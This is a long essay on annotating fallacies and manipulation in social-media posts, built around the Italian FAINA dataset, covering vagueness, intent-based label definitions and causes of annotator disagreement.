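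Later research is mixed on whether vagueness helps candidates. In the laboratory elections of *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022), candidates often chose ambiguous platforms, and voters gave them notable support. Voters away from the centre liked these platforms more when one of the candidates was a known centrist. The paper cites Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as a real example of systematic ambiguity. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* reports a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 election. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, hurt her against Elizabeth Warren among some respondents, and lowered her favourability relative to Trump. Vagueness may work less well for a well-known politician whose rivals are ready to point it out.

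Vagueness may leave voters worse off even if it wins votes. Tolvanen (2024) argues from a theoretical model that politicians may choose ambiguous platforms even when voters would want to ban them.

### Innocent reasons for being vague

Knowing that vagueness can benefit a writer does not help an annotator much in judging a particular post, because honest writers are vague too. Twitter limited posts to 280 characters in the years FAINA covers, so a resident asking for a safer crossing had little room to discuss the budget. Writers who include a link may have left the details to the linked page.

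Many posts also rely on shared context. "She's done it again" is unclear to an annotator, but it is clear to followers who have spent the morning talking with the writer about the mayor.

Writers are sometimes vague because they don't know the details. On the night of a flood, "many people are missing" is the most accurate thing a mayor can say, and "214 people are missing" would be misleading if nobody had counted. A rule that rewarded precision would encourage people to make up numbers.

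Negotiators have a further reason to be vague. A minister who announces her lowest acceptable offer will probably get no more than that, so she reports "constructive talks" instead. Hillary Clinton, the most ambiguous Democrat on taxes in the 2008 campaign debates that Tomz and Van Houweling studied, used a similar defence. She refused to take a position on the cap on payroll taxes, saying she did not want to start negotiating before there was a bipartisan process. Her critics could call this evasion, and they might be right even if it was also good tactics, as her supporters could argue.

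### Noticing what is missing

Vagueness is harder to label than loaded language because it can consist of something missing from the post, such as a date that a candidate left out. Piskorski and colleagues count vagueness among the hardest categories for their annotators, because they have to notice "the absence of clarity rather than the presence of persuasion". A reader may feel that the writer has made a meaningful point without being able to say what it was.

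Every sentence leaves something out. "The council repaired the crossing" omits the date, the cost and the contractor, but no sensible annotator would label it vague. An annotator looking for a harmful omission has to imagine what a reader would need to know and then check that the post doesn't provide it. Two careful annotators can easily disagree about what the reader needs. In FAINA, one annotator marked 536 spans as vague and the other marked 802, and their agreement was lower for only one other category.

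Readers may also overlook vague wording. In an experiment reported in *Vagueness as an implicit-encoding persuasive strategy* (Mannaioli, Ansani and colleagues, 2024), people spent less time reading expressions whose intended meaning they could not recover, which suggests that they did not stop to work out what was meant. *The “exaptation” of linguistic implicit strategies* claims that people are also less likely to dispute content that a speaker leaves implicit or vague. Annotators may therefore have to slow down deliberately to catch it.

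The words in the labelled spans are little help in recognising vagueness. The ten words most typical of vagueness in FAINA include "migranti" (migrants), "lavoro" (work), "governo" (government) and "pandemia" (pandemic), but none of the cue words in the guidelines. Most of the ten name the subjects that people were being vague about. Ramponi and colleagues filtered out very common words before they made the list, which may have removed some of the cues.

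One of their own examples shows how much the label depends on the reader. The writer of the post complains that every cent spent on weapons comes out of healthcare, research and education, and says they are therefore not pro-Putin, because Putin "has made a very clear choice" on this. The annotated span is the phrase about the choice, which leaves out what Putin chose. But the complaint about weapons, earlier in the same sentence, strongly suggests he chose weapons over hospitals. A reader who makes that connection will find the post clear enough, and may think the label is a mistake.

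### Three test cases

A useful rule should label vague wording that misleads and leave honest caution alone. Consider three invented statements:

- A campaigner writes, "Problems keep piling up. Vote for change."
- A candidate writes, "Vote for me and I will build a new hospital."
- A scientist writes, "Get vaccinated. It cuts infections by about half, but we don't yet know how long protection lasts."

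In the first example, every reader can think of a different problem, including ones that the mayor didn't cause. Someone worried about crime and someone worried about potholes will both feel that the campaigner agrees with them. The second promises something specific, a hospital, but gives no date, so nobody can ever show that the candidate has broken the promise. The third contains more explicit signs of uncertainty than the other two, and is the most informative.

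The table shows how five possible rules would treat them.

| Rule for applying the label | "Problems keep piling up" | The hospital | The vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post contains a FAINA cue word | No | No | Yes ("about") |
| The wording influences readers and they could misread it | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| The writer is clearly being unclear on purpose | No | No | No |
| Readers cannot recover the missing information | Yes | Yes | Partly |
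| The conclusion needs information that readers cannot recover, and the writer does not admit the gap | Yes | Yes | No |

Searching for cue words gives exactly the wrong result. FAINA's broader test about misreading works better, but some readers will take "about half" to mean that the vaccine doesn't work. The exclusion for harmless phrases does not clearly cover the scientist's statement, because she is also trying to influence people. Under the Commission's approach her statement goes unlabelled, but so do the other two, because an annotator can only guess at the motives of the campaigner and the candidate.

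The fourth rule uses Mannaioli and colleagues' idea of unrecoverable meaning. It correctly doesn't flag "about half", because readers know roughly what number the scientist means. However, readers can't tell how long protection lasts, so the rule would flag that statement as well as the minister's "constructive talks".

The last rule separates the scientist's statement from the other two because she tells readers what she doesn't know. Annotators can also use the rule to record the missing information and the conclusion that depends on it. For the campaigner, they would write "which problems, and did the mayor cause them?" An annotator would drop the label if the campaigner had listed the problems earlier in the thread, or the candidate had linked to a building schedule.

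Under this rule, a candidate could still escape the label by adding "details to follow", so annotators should exempt a statement only if the writer says what is unknown and why, as in "I can't give a date until the region approves the money". Admitting uncertainty can also be a tactic. Tobacco companies spent decades saying that the link between smoking and cancer needed more research. Their statements would escape this label, although an annotator might use FAINA's "doubt" category instead.

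The rule would also label many ordinary promises, since about half of the tax proposals in the 2008 debates lacked a definite amount or direction. For these, the label would mean only that the promise is incomplete. A voter might reasonably want to know that, but an incomplete promise doesn't show that the candidate reasoned badly or tried to deceive anyone.

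## Should a label depend on what the author intended?

Several of FAINA's definitions are *intent-based definitions*, which means annotators must judge whether the author had a certain purpose before applying the label. The text may not show that purpose. For example, a candidate who promises a hospital without giving a date may be planning to break the promise or may be waiting for a budget, and the post reads the same either way.

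### Purpose words in the FAINA guidelines

Ramponi and colleagues begin with a general definition of fallacies that includes both deliberate and accidental ones. Their definitions of individual categories are less consistent about intent.

| Category | Wording about the author's purpose |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The author questions someone's credibility "intentionally" |
| Flag waving | The author "intentionally" plays on a sense of belonging to a country, group or ideology |
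| Strawman | The author misinterprets an argument "for the purpose of more easily attacking it" |
| Appeal to emotion | The author influences the audience "intentionally or unintentionally" |
| Loaded language | The words must play a part in the argument, "regardless of intentionality" |
| Vagueness | If intent is unclear, annotators judge whether readers could misinterpret the text |

The inconsistency probably arises because the definitions were borrowed from different sources. The definition of doubt comes from the 2019 list of propaganda techniques, and most people think of propaganda as deliberate. The strawman definition comes from Musi and colleagues.

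For the doubt label, the word "intentionally" in the definition makes almost no difference, because it is hard to question someone's credibility by accident. In the guidelines' example, the author recalls that Italy and Europe said "never again" after the Lampedusa shipwreck, and adds, "Maybe they really believed it." Whether sincere or sarcastic, the author is deliberately raising the question of whether they meant it. A shorter definition in the same paper omits "intentionally", and few labels would change if annotators used it instead.

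The word matters more for flag waving. Annotators often find this fallacy in hashtags, such as party names or #FridaysForFuture, the name of a climate movement. But the guidelines exclude hashtags that only help people find posts on a topic. Suppose a student writes, "The march starts at ten outside the station #FridaysForFuture." She may have added the hashtag to help other marchers find the post, which the guidelines exclude, to stir their loyalty, which is closer to flag waving, or for both reasons.

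The strawman definition requires deliberate misinterpretation, which is odd because people normally misinterpret things by accident. Someone who does it on purpose has understood the argument and is misrepresenting it. Read literally, the definition excludes honest mistakes, so a resident who misreads a map and attacks the mayor for banning cars has not made a strawman. Many annotators would still want to apply the label, since the post misleads other readers as much as a deliberate distortion would.

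The definition of cherry picking doesn't mention purpose, but the label still depends on the author's state of mind. Annotators are supposed to choose it when the author selected evidence for a conclusion he already held, and hasty generalisation when he drew the conclusion from the evidence. The guidelines' example of cherry picking is a post about the river Dora. Its author may have doubted global warming for years or reached his conclusion on the bridge that morning.

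### The rule for unclear intent

When the author's intent is unclear, a text counts as vague under the guidelines if readers could misinterpret it. This is a *reader-based rule*, which decides a label by how a text could affect readers, whatever the author meant. The guidelines do not explicitly cover cases where the intent is clear, but the rule implies that clear intent can decide the label.

Annotators may therefore switch from one test to another partway through labelling a post. Suppose a council writes, "Many residents have asked for changes to the crossing", and three annotators consider whether "many" is vague:

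- The first thinks the council is obviously just reporting what it heard, and leaves the word unlabelled.
- The second thinks the council is obviously hiding a small number, and labels it.
- The third cannot tell, decides that readers could overestimate the number, and labels it.

All three have followed the rule. The second and third agree on the label for different reasons, which FAINA does not record. A researcher who counts its vagueness spans therefore cannot tell how many were labelled because they looked like deliberate evasion and how many only because they might confuse someone.

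Annotators also still have to guess about intent under this rule, because they must first decide whether the intent is clear. The first annotator was so confident in the council that she never considered whether readers might misunderstand it.

### Does manipulation require intent?

Philosophers disagree about how much intent manipulation requires. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys their views. Most of the accounts it discusses treat manipulation as trickery, pressure, or influence that bypasses reason. Many also require the manipulator to have certain aims or knowledge.

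Suppose three residents post the same words: "The mayor wants to ban cars. That would kill the town." The mayor has proposed only a lower speed limit.

- Anna read the whole announcement but misunderstood an unclear map that seemed to show closed streets.
- Bruno copied the claim from a leaflet without checking it, because it suited his side.
- Carla knew that the plan was only a speed limit and wanted to make people angry.

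The table shows whether each post counts as manipulation under three views, and whether it counts as a fallacy if "fallacy" means breaking a rule of discussion.

| Author | Manipulators must know their reasons are bad | Carelessness is enough | Only the kind of influence matters | A fallacy is a broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bruno | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carla | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

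Claudia Mills holds the first view. She describes a manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, knowing they are bad. This definition is lenient towards Bruno, although he took no more care over the truth than Carla did.

Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting people to do what one wants and recklessness about how one does it. Michael Klenk similarly thinks that manipulators are careless about whether their methods give people good reasons.

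Baron adds that manipulators need not be aware of their own aims. Kate Manne illustrates this with Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan seems to be trying to make them feel guilty, but she does not consciously intend to. If Manne is right, asking authors what they intended would not always reveal manipulation, because someone like Joan would sincerely deny trying to manipulate anyone.

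Noggle also considers software that tries out different content and keeps whatever wins a candidate the most votes. The software might end up with messages that play on guilt or fear, even though nobody chose them for that reason. One response is that manipulation requires no state of mind, so only the kind of influence matters. Noggle expects many people to dislike this answer, and Anna's case supports them, since the answer would make her a manipulator for misreading a map. Another response is to hold the designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent such messages.

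Fallacy theorists more often judge the argument than the person. For van Eemeren and Grootendorst, all three residents break the rule against attacking a strawman, whatever their motives. *Four Reasons There are No Fallacies?* defines a fallacy as a common mistake in reasoning that is characteristically deceptive, but does not require the person arguing to intend to deceive.

Walton distinguished *paralogisms* (errors of reasoning) from *sophisms* (deceptive tactics). In the traditional sense of these words, Anna has committed a paralogism and Carla a sophism. Walton tried to define both without referring to intention, by looking at how a move works in a conversation. Since Anna and Carla wrote the same words, any difference would have to appear in what they did next. If the mayor explained the map, Anna might withdraw her claim while Carla might keep repeating hers, but an annotator with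 a single post doesn't see their replies.

Annotators can label a post a strawman without settling the philosophical dispute, because the label describes the text rather than its author. It would be unfair to call Anna a manipulator, but her post misrepresents the mayor as badly as Carla's does. Any definition that gives the two posts different labels requires information that is not in the text.

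### An argument that careful annotators will still disagree

This suggests an argument against putting purpose words in guidelines:

1. Some labels apply only if the author had a certain purpose.
2. A short post seldom reveals its author's purpose.
3. Annotators fill the gap with assumptions about the author.
4. Therefore, annotators will disagree about these labels, however careful they are.

The conclusion follows only if different annotators also make different assumptions. Two annotators who both assume the worst of everyone would wrongly agree that Anna's post is a deliberate distortion.

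The first premise is true of the strawman definition as written and of the European Commission's vagueness category, which covers only deliberate vagueness. It is only trivially true of doubt, because practically everyone who questions someone's credibility means to. The premise also concerns what the guidelines require, and annotators may not follow them exactly. An annotator who sees that a post distorts the mayor's plan may label it a strawman without considering why the author distorted the plan.

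### Can readers work out an author's purpose?

The second premise is too broad. Many posts, such as "Vote for change", are obviously meant to persuade people, but readers can seldom tell from a post whether its author knows that a claim is false or unfair.

Annotators can look beyond the post for evidence of intent. If a politician keeps saying "car ban" after the mayor has publicly corrected him, he probably isn't making an innocent mistake. The strength of this evidence depends on how often honest people do the same. Suppose 80% of deliberate distorters repeat a claim after a correction, but only 20% of honest misreaders do. Distorters are then four times as likely to repeat it, so a repetition multiplies the odds of deliberate distortion by four.

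| | Trusting annotator | Suspicious annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of deliberate distortion at first | 20% | 80% |
| After one correction and repetition | 50% | 94% |
| After a second correction and repetition | 80% | 98% |

The gap between the annotators shrinks from 60 percentage points to 44 after the first repetition, and to 18 after the second if it is as informative as the first. A long enough record can bring them close to agreement. But they may also disagree about the 80% and the 20%. Someone who sincerely thinks a 30 km/h limit amounts to a car ban will keep saying so however often the mayor objects.

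Research on sarcasm provides some support for this reply. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) reports that authors' posting histories seemed to help predict whether they meant a tweet sarcastically, but did not help predict whether outside readers would see it that way. An author's past posts can thus contain information about intent that readers of a single post miss.

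FAINA's annotators had little access to such records because Ramponi and colleagues took at most one post per user for each month and topic, partly so that nobody could profile the users. The second premise is therefore well supported for this dataset.

Sarcasm also allows a more direct test, because researchers can ask authors what they meant. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic tweet and three non-sarcastic ones they had already posted. The users had to explain why the first was sarcastic and rewrite it without sarcasm. After quality checks, including a linguist's review of the sarcastic tweets, 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets remained.

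Oprea and Magdy then had three other people label tweets from the collection and took the majority answer. These readers missed 30% of the sarcasm that authors had intended, and 45% of the tweets they called sarcastic were not meant that way. So for every 100 sarcastic tweets, they recognised about 70 and wrongly labelled about 57 others as sarcastic. For each of those 57, at least two of the three readers saw sarcasm that the author did not intend.

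Readers can miss sarcasm that an author intended. Oprea and Magdy looked at an older collection of tweets that annotators had labelled after hashtags such as #sarcasm were removed. Of the 831 tweets that originally had such a tag, the annotators labelled 58% as not sarcastic. Some of those labels may be right, because people also use the hashtag to talk about sarcasm, as in "#sarcasm annoys me!"

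Deliberate distortion should be harder to recognise than sarcasm. Sarcastic authors usually want at least some readers to notice the sarcasm, while Carla's post works best if nobody notices the distortion. Researchers also can't reliably label deliberate distortion by asking authors, because Anna and Carla would both say they believed the mayor wanted to ban cars.

### What readers assume

The third premise is that annotators fill the gap with assumptions. They can instead leave a passage unlabelled when they are unsure, as the European Commission recommends, or rely on visible cues. For the label "doubt", the FAINA guidelines list question marks, words such as "maybe", and phrases such as "are we sure that…?", so an annotator can find most cases without thinking about the author.

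Gajewska, Budzynska and colleagues (2026), in *How Ethos and Pathos Appeals Resonate in Reader Interpretations*, studied how much readers add to a text. They used 2,018 English sentences from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Readers had written 9,851 interpretations of these sentences, about five for each. The researchers used two language models to label the sentences and interpretations for *ethos*, here meaning support for or attacks on someone's credibility, and *pathos*, an attempt to arouse emotion.

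Interpretations had the same ethos label as the original sentence in 74.2% of cases and the same pathos label in 70.4%. Only 15.9% of sentences matched all their interpretations on both labels. One sentence described Juneteenth, the American holiday marking the end of slavery, as a celebration of "the white spirit" and of many white people's lack of racism. One reader called this claim bizarre, while another took it to be about white people's role in emancipation.

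Emotive sentences and those about someone's credibility produced more varied interpretations. All interpretations of a sentence shared one ethos label for 67.2% of sentences with neutral ethos, compared with 30.3% of sentences attacking someone's credibility.

These differences may partly reflect errors in the labels. When two experts labelled a sample of 100 texts, they agreed on ethos for 71% and on pathos for 69%, so unreliable labelling alone might explain mismatches in 26% to 30% of interpretations. Neutral labels were also the most common, so neutral sentences would match their interpretations more often by chance. Nobody asked the original authors what they meant, so the study compares readers' interpretations with the text, not with the author's intent.

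The researchers' manual analysis is more relevant to the third premise. They looked for reasons the labels differed and recorded 224 cases. They attributed 120 (54%) to the readers' values, party loyalties, social position or personal experience, and another 20 to missing context. These explanations are the researchers' own, but they fit the idea that readers fill gaps with their own beliefs.

There is also some evidence for the unstated premise that annotators make different assumptions. Oprea and Magdy cite a study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled for sarcasm. Indian and American annotators disagreed more than annotators of the same nationality did. *The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (2020) describes a more precise test, comparing authors' own labels with those of readers from the same and different backgrounds.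 Researchers could do something similar with political posts by asking supporters and opponents of an author's party whether a distortion was deliberate.

An annotator's politics could easily affect their judgment of whether an author meant to manipulate readers. Noggle cites Sarah Skwire, who criticised two economists for calling sales practices manipulative because those practices led consumers to make choices the economists considered irrational. An annotator who finds a post's conclusion absurd may likewise conclude too quickly that the author is trying to trick people.

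### Do purpose words lower agreement?

FAINA's annotators agreed more, in at least some cases, on categories whose definitions require a purpose than on categories whose definitions don't. If the argument were right, they should have agreed least on the first group. Agreement on the label, measured by gamma-cat, was 0.71 for doubt, 0.57 for flag waving and 0.56 for strawman, which require a purpose. It was 0.47 for appeal to emotion, 0.44 for loaded language and 0.37 for vagueness, which don't. Across all categories, it was 0.54.

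Six categories are too few to show that purpose words help, and the categories differ in many other ways. Doubt, the category with the highest agreement in FAINA, also has some of the clearest cues. Cherry picking had the lowest agreement, at 0.34, which may be partly because annotators have to guess whether the conclusion or the evidence came first. But the figures are evidence against the claim that a purpose word makes disagreement unavoidable. The two annotators may have agreed because they ignored the word or came to share assumptions over five rounds of discussion.

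Another way to test the argument is to use texts whose writers had a known assignment. For *CoCoLoFA*, Yeh, Wan and Huang (2024) paid 143 people online to write comments on 648 news articles. They usually asked for a comment containing one of eight fallacies, such as a false dilemma or a slippery slope, and otherwise for a comment without a fallacy. Writers saw suggested improvements from GPT-4, a language model, but had to type everything themselves and followed the suggestions completely in only 3% of comments. They produced 7,706 comments, of which 4,576 were supposed to contain a fallacy.

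Two experts with doctorates in linguistics then labelled all 237 comments on 20 of the articles. The table gives some of the results as Cohen's kappa.

| Category | First expert and assignment | Second expert and assignment | The two experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to majority | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Appeal to worse problems | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Slippery slope | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Hasty generalisation | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
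| False dilemma | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| No fallacy | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Average of all nine categories | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The experts sometimes saw a different fallacy from the one the writer had been told to commit. More often they disagreed about whether a comment contained a fallacy at all. One comment argued that lawmakers should follow the majority because "That's what democracy is about." Both experts noticed an appeal to authority, but one thought it was a legitimate point about what democracy means.

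Yeh and colleagues ask whether the writer, the reader or someone else should decide which fallacy a text contains. Their figures do not support always deferring to the writer, because a writer who is told to produce a false dilemma may fail, and then an expert who finds none is right. Some of the assigned false dilemmas may also have been hard to see. GPT-4 had been told to make the fallacies as subtle as possible, and the same experts' agreement with existing false dilemma labels was higher on ordinary Reddit comments, at 0.56 and 0.41.

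On average, the experts also agreed with each other about as much as they agreed with the assignments. If the main difficulty were working out what the writer was trying to do, they should have agreed with each other much more than with the assignments. None of the eight definitions required an intent to mislead, so wording about the author's purpose cannot explain the disagreement, and careful people disagree about fallacies for many other reasons.

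Annotators often cannot know an author's purpose, as the argument says, but this does not necessarily make them disagree. Agreement can also be misleading, as it was when most readers saw sarcasm that the author had not intended. If two annotators agree that a distortion was deliberate, they read the post the same way, but their agreement is weak evidence of what the author was thinking.

### Possible remedies

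The simplest remedy is to remove intent from the definitions. A strawman could be defined as any post that attributes to someone a position they did not take and then attacks it. Annotators would compare the post with what the opponent said, without guessing at motives. For vagueness, annotators could always judge whether readers might misunderstand the post. That still requires a guess, but researchers can check it by asking readers what they took the post to mean.

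If labels ignore intent, Anna and Carla get the same one. This is a loss for anyone studying disinformation, which differs from misinformation in its intent to deceive. Publishing the label could also be unfair to Anna, because many people hear "strawman" as an accusation of dishonesty. A short note such as "the plan does not ban cars" would avoid this. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly suggests that identifying what is objectionable about an influence is often more useful than agreeing on a definition of manipulation.

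**A separate label for intent.** Annotators could first label the distortion, then record whether it seems deliberate, careless or honest, or that they cannot tell, and rate their confidence. This keeps information that the first remedy discards, and researchers who do not trust the intent labels can ignore them. However, the extra label would add to annotation time. FAINA already required about 380 person-hours for 1,440 posts, about 16 minutes each, and another 20 seconds for each of its 11,064 spans would add about 61 hours.

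Confidence ratings may also make guesses look more reliable than they are. On average, the experts who labelled the commissioned comments rated their confidence 4.53 out of 5 and their need for more context only 1.59, although they often disagreed. A written reason would be more useful than a number because other people can check a reason such as "He repeated the claim after the mayor corrected him". Yeh and colleagues recommend collecting a written reason for every fallacy label.

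Annotators might find it easier to compare posts than to rate each one. *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020), a survey of research on detecting opinions in text, recommends showing annotators four sentences and asking which is the most sarcastic and which the least. Researchers can turn many such choices into a ranking. The same method could rank distortions by how deliberate they seem, but it would not separate honest mistakes from deliberate distortions, because even the most suspicious of four posts might be innocent.

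**Context about the author.** Annotators could be shown the author's name, earlier posts and replies to corrections. This is the only remedy that gives them better evidence about intent, and it lets them read a post more as ordinary readers do, who can usually see who wrote it. But it compromises the authors' privacy, which Ramponi and colleagues took care to protect, and makes it easier for annotators to judge a post by its author's party. And if identical posts by Anna and Carla get different labels, software given only the text cannot learn the difference.

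For most purposes, I would leave intent out of the main label and record it separately only when there is specific evidence of it, such as the author repeating a claim after a correction.

Researchers who supply context could have annotators label each post before seeing the author's record, then label it again afterwards. Keeping both sets of labels would let anyone check how many changed, and whether they changed more often for one party's posts than for another's.

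## Why annotators disagree and how far guidelines help

Annotators would still disagree even if no definition depended on the author's intent. FAINA's two annotators discussed their differences in five rounds and updated the written guidelines after each one, but they still labelled many passages differently.

### Two annotators and five rounds

Ramponi and colleagues searched Twitter for 436 Italian keywords about migration, climate change and public health. For each topic, they kept the ten posts with the most likes and retweets in each month from January 2019 to December 2022, for a total of 1,440 posts.

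The annotators were a woman and a man, both native speakers of Italian with a background in linguistics and language technology, who did the labelling as part of their jobs. After a pilot, they worked through rounds of 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720 posts. Each round had four steps:

1. Each annotator labelled the posts alone.
2. They discussed every passage where their labels or boundaries differed.
3. They corrected differences that came from mistakes or lapses of attention, and kept the rest.
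4. They updated the guidelines and their labels from earlier rounds.

At the end, the two annotators rechecked all their labels for consistency. The work took about 380 person-hours and produced 11,064 spans, 5,279 from annotator A and 5,785 from annotator B.

After discussion, the annotators' gamma agreement scores were 0.62 for finding spans and 0.54 for classifying them, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two newcomers working only from the written guidelines would probably agree less.

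Discussion raised agreement in every round, to between 0.6 and 0.7 for finding spans and between 0.5 and 0.6 for classifying them. The gains were smaller in later rounds, partly because the annotators agreed more before they talked. They also became less willing to give way, which Ramponi and colleagues suspect was because they understood the categories better. Another possible reason is that the last round contained half of all the posts, which may have left less time to argue about each one.

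Agreement varied widely between categories. The table gives each annotator's number of spans, with their average length in tokens in brackets.

| Category | Annotator A | Annotator B | Agreement on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 236 (16.8) | 246 (15.4) | 0.71 |
| Slogan | 190 (3.4) | 194 (3.5) | 0.71 |
| Strawman | 67 (34.9) | 42 (38.5) | 0.56 |
| False dilemma | 44 (16.6) | 46 (15.2) | 0.56 |
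| Name calling | 561 (2.5) | 563 (2.7) | 0.56 |
| Appeal to emotion | 1,022 (5.7) | 1,047 (4.5) | 0.47 |
| Loaded language | 1,064 (2.8) | 1,420 (2.4) | 0.44 |
| Vagueness | 536 (9.5) | 802 (8.9) | 0.37 |
| Cherry picking | 52 (28.2) | 42 (29.5) | 0.34 |

Annotators can use a label about equally often and still disagree a lot about where it applies. The annotators applied the name-calling label to almost the same number of spans, but their agreement on it was only 0.56.

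Comparing span counts can also exaggerate disagreement. B marked 33% more spans of loaded language than A, but B's spans were shorter. Multiplying the number of spans by their average length gives about 3,400 tokens for B and 3,000 for A, a gap of only 14%. Some of the extra spans probably came from B splitting up passages that A had marked as one. The guidelines don't say how close together loaded words must be to count as one span. For vagueness, the same calculation gives about 7,100 tokens for B and 5,100 for A, a gap of 40%, which suggests that B considered more of the text vague.

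### The "American study" post

The post from the FadeIT data that cites an "American study" dates from June 2021. It says that a mutation spreads four times faster, "but" that something is needed, and it uses an emoji instead of a noun for the thing needed. Ramponi and Tonelli print both annotators' labels for each of the post's 16 tokens.

| Part of the post | Tokens | One annotator | The other annotator |
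|---|---|---|---|
| "American study" | 2 | Appeal to authority, vagueness | Appeal to authority, vagueness |
| The colon | 1 | Appeal to authority | Appeal to authority |
| The claim about the mutation | 9 | Evading the burden of proof | No label |
| "But" | 1 | Evading the burden of proof | Doubt |
| The clause about what is needed | 3 | Evading the burden of proof, hasty generalisation | Doubt |

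The two annotators agree completely on the first three tokens. Both extend the appeal to authority to the colon, as the guidelines require, but leave the colon out of the vague span. They agree on nothing in the other 13 tokens. If each label on each token counts once, they used 25 labels between them and shared 5, or 20%. Their agreement looks higher if only the categories found in the post are compared, because they share two out of five, or 40%.

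The disagreement about the burden of proof is over what counts as support. One could argue that an unnamed study is no support, since readers can't look it up, or that the author offered poor support, which the first two labels already cover. Either answer follows the guidelines, because they don't say whether a weak appeal to authority leaves a claim unsupported.

The guidelines list "ma" ("but") as a common sign of doubt, and the doubt label starts at that word. But it is unclear whose credibility the writer is questioning, and the writer may just be adding a recommendation. The hasty generalisation label is also defensible, because the guidelines allow it for overly broad statements that mention no sample. An annotator who thought the recommendation was sensible might not have found it too broad.

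More discussion could have produced a single set of labels for this post, but only if one annotator gave up a reasonable reading or both adopted a new rule. A rule that a claim with any cited source never evades the burden of proof would settle this case, but it would also exempt invented claims that begin with "studies show".

### Causes of disagreement

*Human label variation* means differences between annotators that arise because more than one reading is reasonable, and that remain after mistakes are removed. Not all disagreement is of this kind. The table lists seven common causes of disagreement, with examples and possible remedies.

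| Cause | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | A tired annotator overlooks an insult | Shorter sessions and a second check |
| Overlapping categories | A claim rests on an unnamed study | A rule about which labels can go together |
| Span boundaries | A strawman could start at the original claim or at the distorted one | Dividing the text into units beforehand |
| Missing context | "She's done it again" | Showing the rest of the conversation |
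| Different thresholds | Only one annotator thinks "many residents" could mislead | Worked examples of borderline cases |
| Political views | Only one annotator hears "illegal immigrant" as loaded | Annotators with different politics |
| Unclear intent | A post distorts a plan, perhaps by accident | Definitions without purpose words |

Boundaries are the easiest of these to deal with. Bonial, Blodgett and colleagues (2022), in *The Search for Agreement on Logical Fallacy Annotation of an Infodemic*, had two trained linguists look for five kinds of fallacy in texts about COVID-19. In a pilot, the annotators could label any stretch of text, and they disagreed enormously about where to put the labels. The researchers then divided each document into sentences and had the annotators label every one. This removes arguments about boundaries but makes the labels less precise, because labelling a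 40-word sentence as an appeal to emotion doesn't show which words make the appeal.

Rules about missing context can make annotators agree without helping them identify manipulative posts. For example, researchers can tell annotators to leave a post unlabelled if it replies to something they can't see. The annotators will then all leave it blank, even if it is a strawman that people in the original conversation would have recognised at once.

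Thresholds are harder to align because annotators may already understand the definition in the same way. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes a similar problem in judging whether one sentence follows from another. If the second sentence adds a small, plausible detail, some annotators accept it as implied and others reject it on a stricter standard. When a writer skips a step in an argument, annotators looking for fallacies must likewise decide whether to fill in the step or label the claim as unsupported.

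There is less direct evidence about politics. *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus* (Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early group sessions, annotators with different expertise or preconceptions tended to make different judgements, which lowered agreement. It does not separate political preconceptions from other kinds or measure the effect. Ramponi and colleagues give their annotators' ages, genders and training but not their politics. Even if they had, two annotators would be too few to separate the effect of politics from that of personality.

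### Inconsistency and genuine disagreement

An *enthymeme* is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. For example, one person tweets that they refuse a COVID-19 vaccine because they want to have babies, and readers have to supply the false premise that the vaccine causes infertility. Enthymemes are not always fallacies, but annotators have to fill in similar gaps when they label a fallacy.

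In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had five annotators look for enthymemes in 1,482 English tweets, 1,169 about COVID-19 and 313 about immigration. At least three people labelled each tweet independently, and all five labelled a shared set of 186. Anyone who found an enthymeme had to write out its premises and conclusion, including the unstated part, so the researchers could see the reasoning behind the label.

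They distinguish *inconsistency*, which comes from the difficulty of the task, from *genuine disagreement*, which comes from differences in how people interpret a text. Missing a reference that a news search would have explained is an example of inconsistency. Genuine disagreement can't be settled by looking something up.

One tweet calls for a continued crackdown on gangs involved in immigration crime and praises the National Crime Agency, a British police body. One annotator connected the agency's work to the goal of the crackdown, another reconstructed the argument differently, and a third saw no enthymeme. Pastor and Oostdijk accept all three responses.

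Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons. In one angry tweet, the writer accuses officials of using false data to recommend COVID-19 vaccines for children and says it is all about "SOCIALIST control". Two annotators labelled it an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. One thought the missing premise was that using false data is an outrage that requires action, while the other thought it was that the officials were pursuing control instead of public health. A dataset that kept only the labels would not show this difference.

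Better rules reduced some of the disagreement. During training, three students labelled four successive sets of tweets. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme rose from only 0.018 on the first set to 0.454 by the third, after the researchers had required them to write out each argument and specified which political topics counted.

Agreement fell to 0.310 on the fourth set. The researchers attribute this to one annotator, whose work got worse over runs of consecutive tweets, especially near the end of a set. But that annotator reached a kappa of 0.746 with one of the others on the same set, so either the lapses don't fully explain the drop, or two people can agree closely while one of them is working badly.

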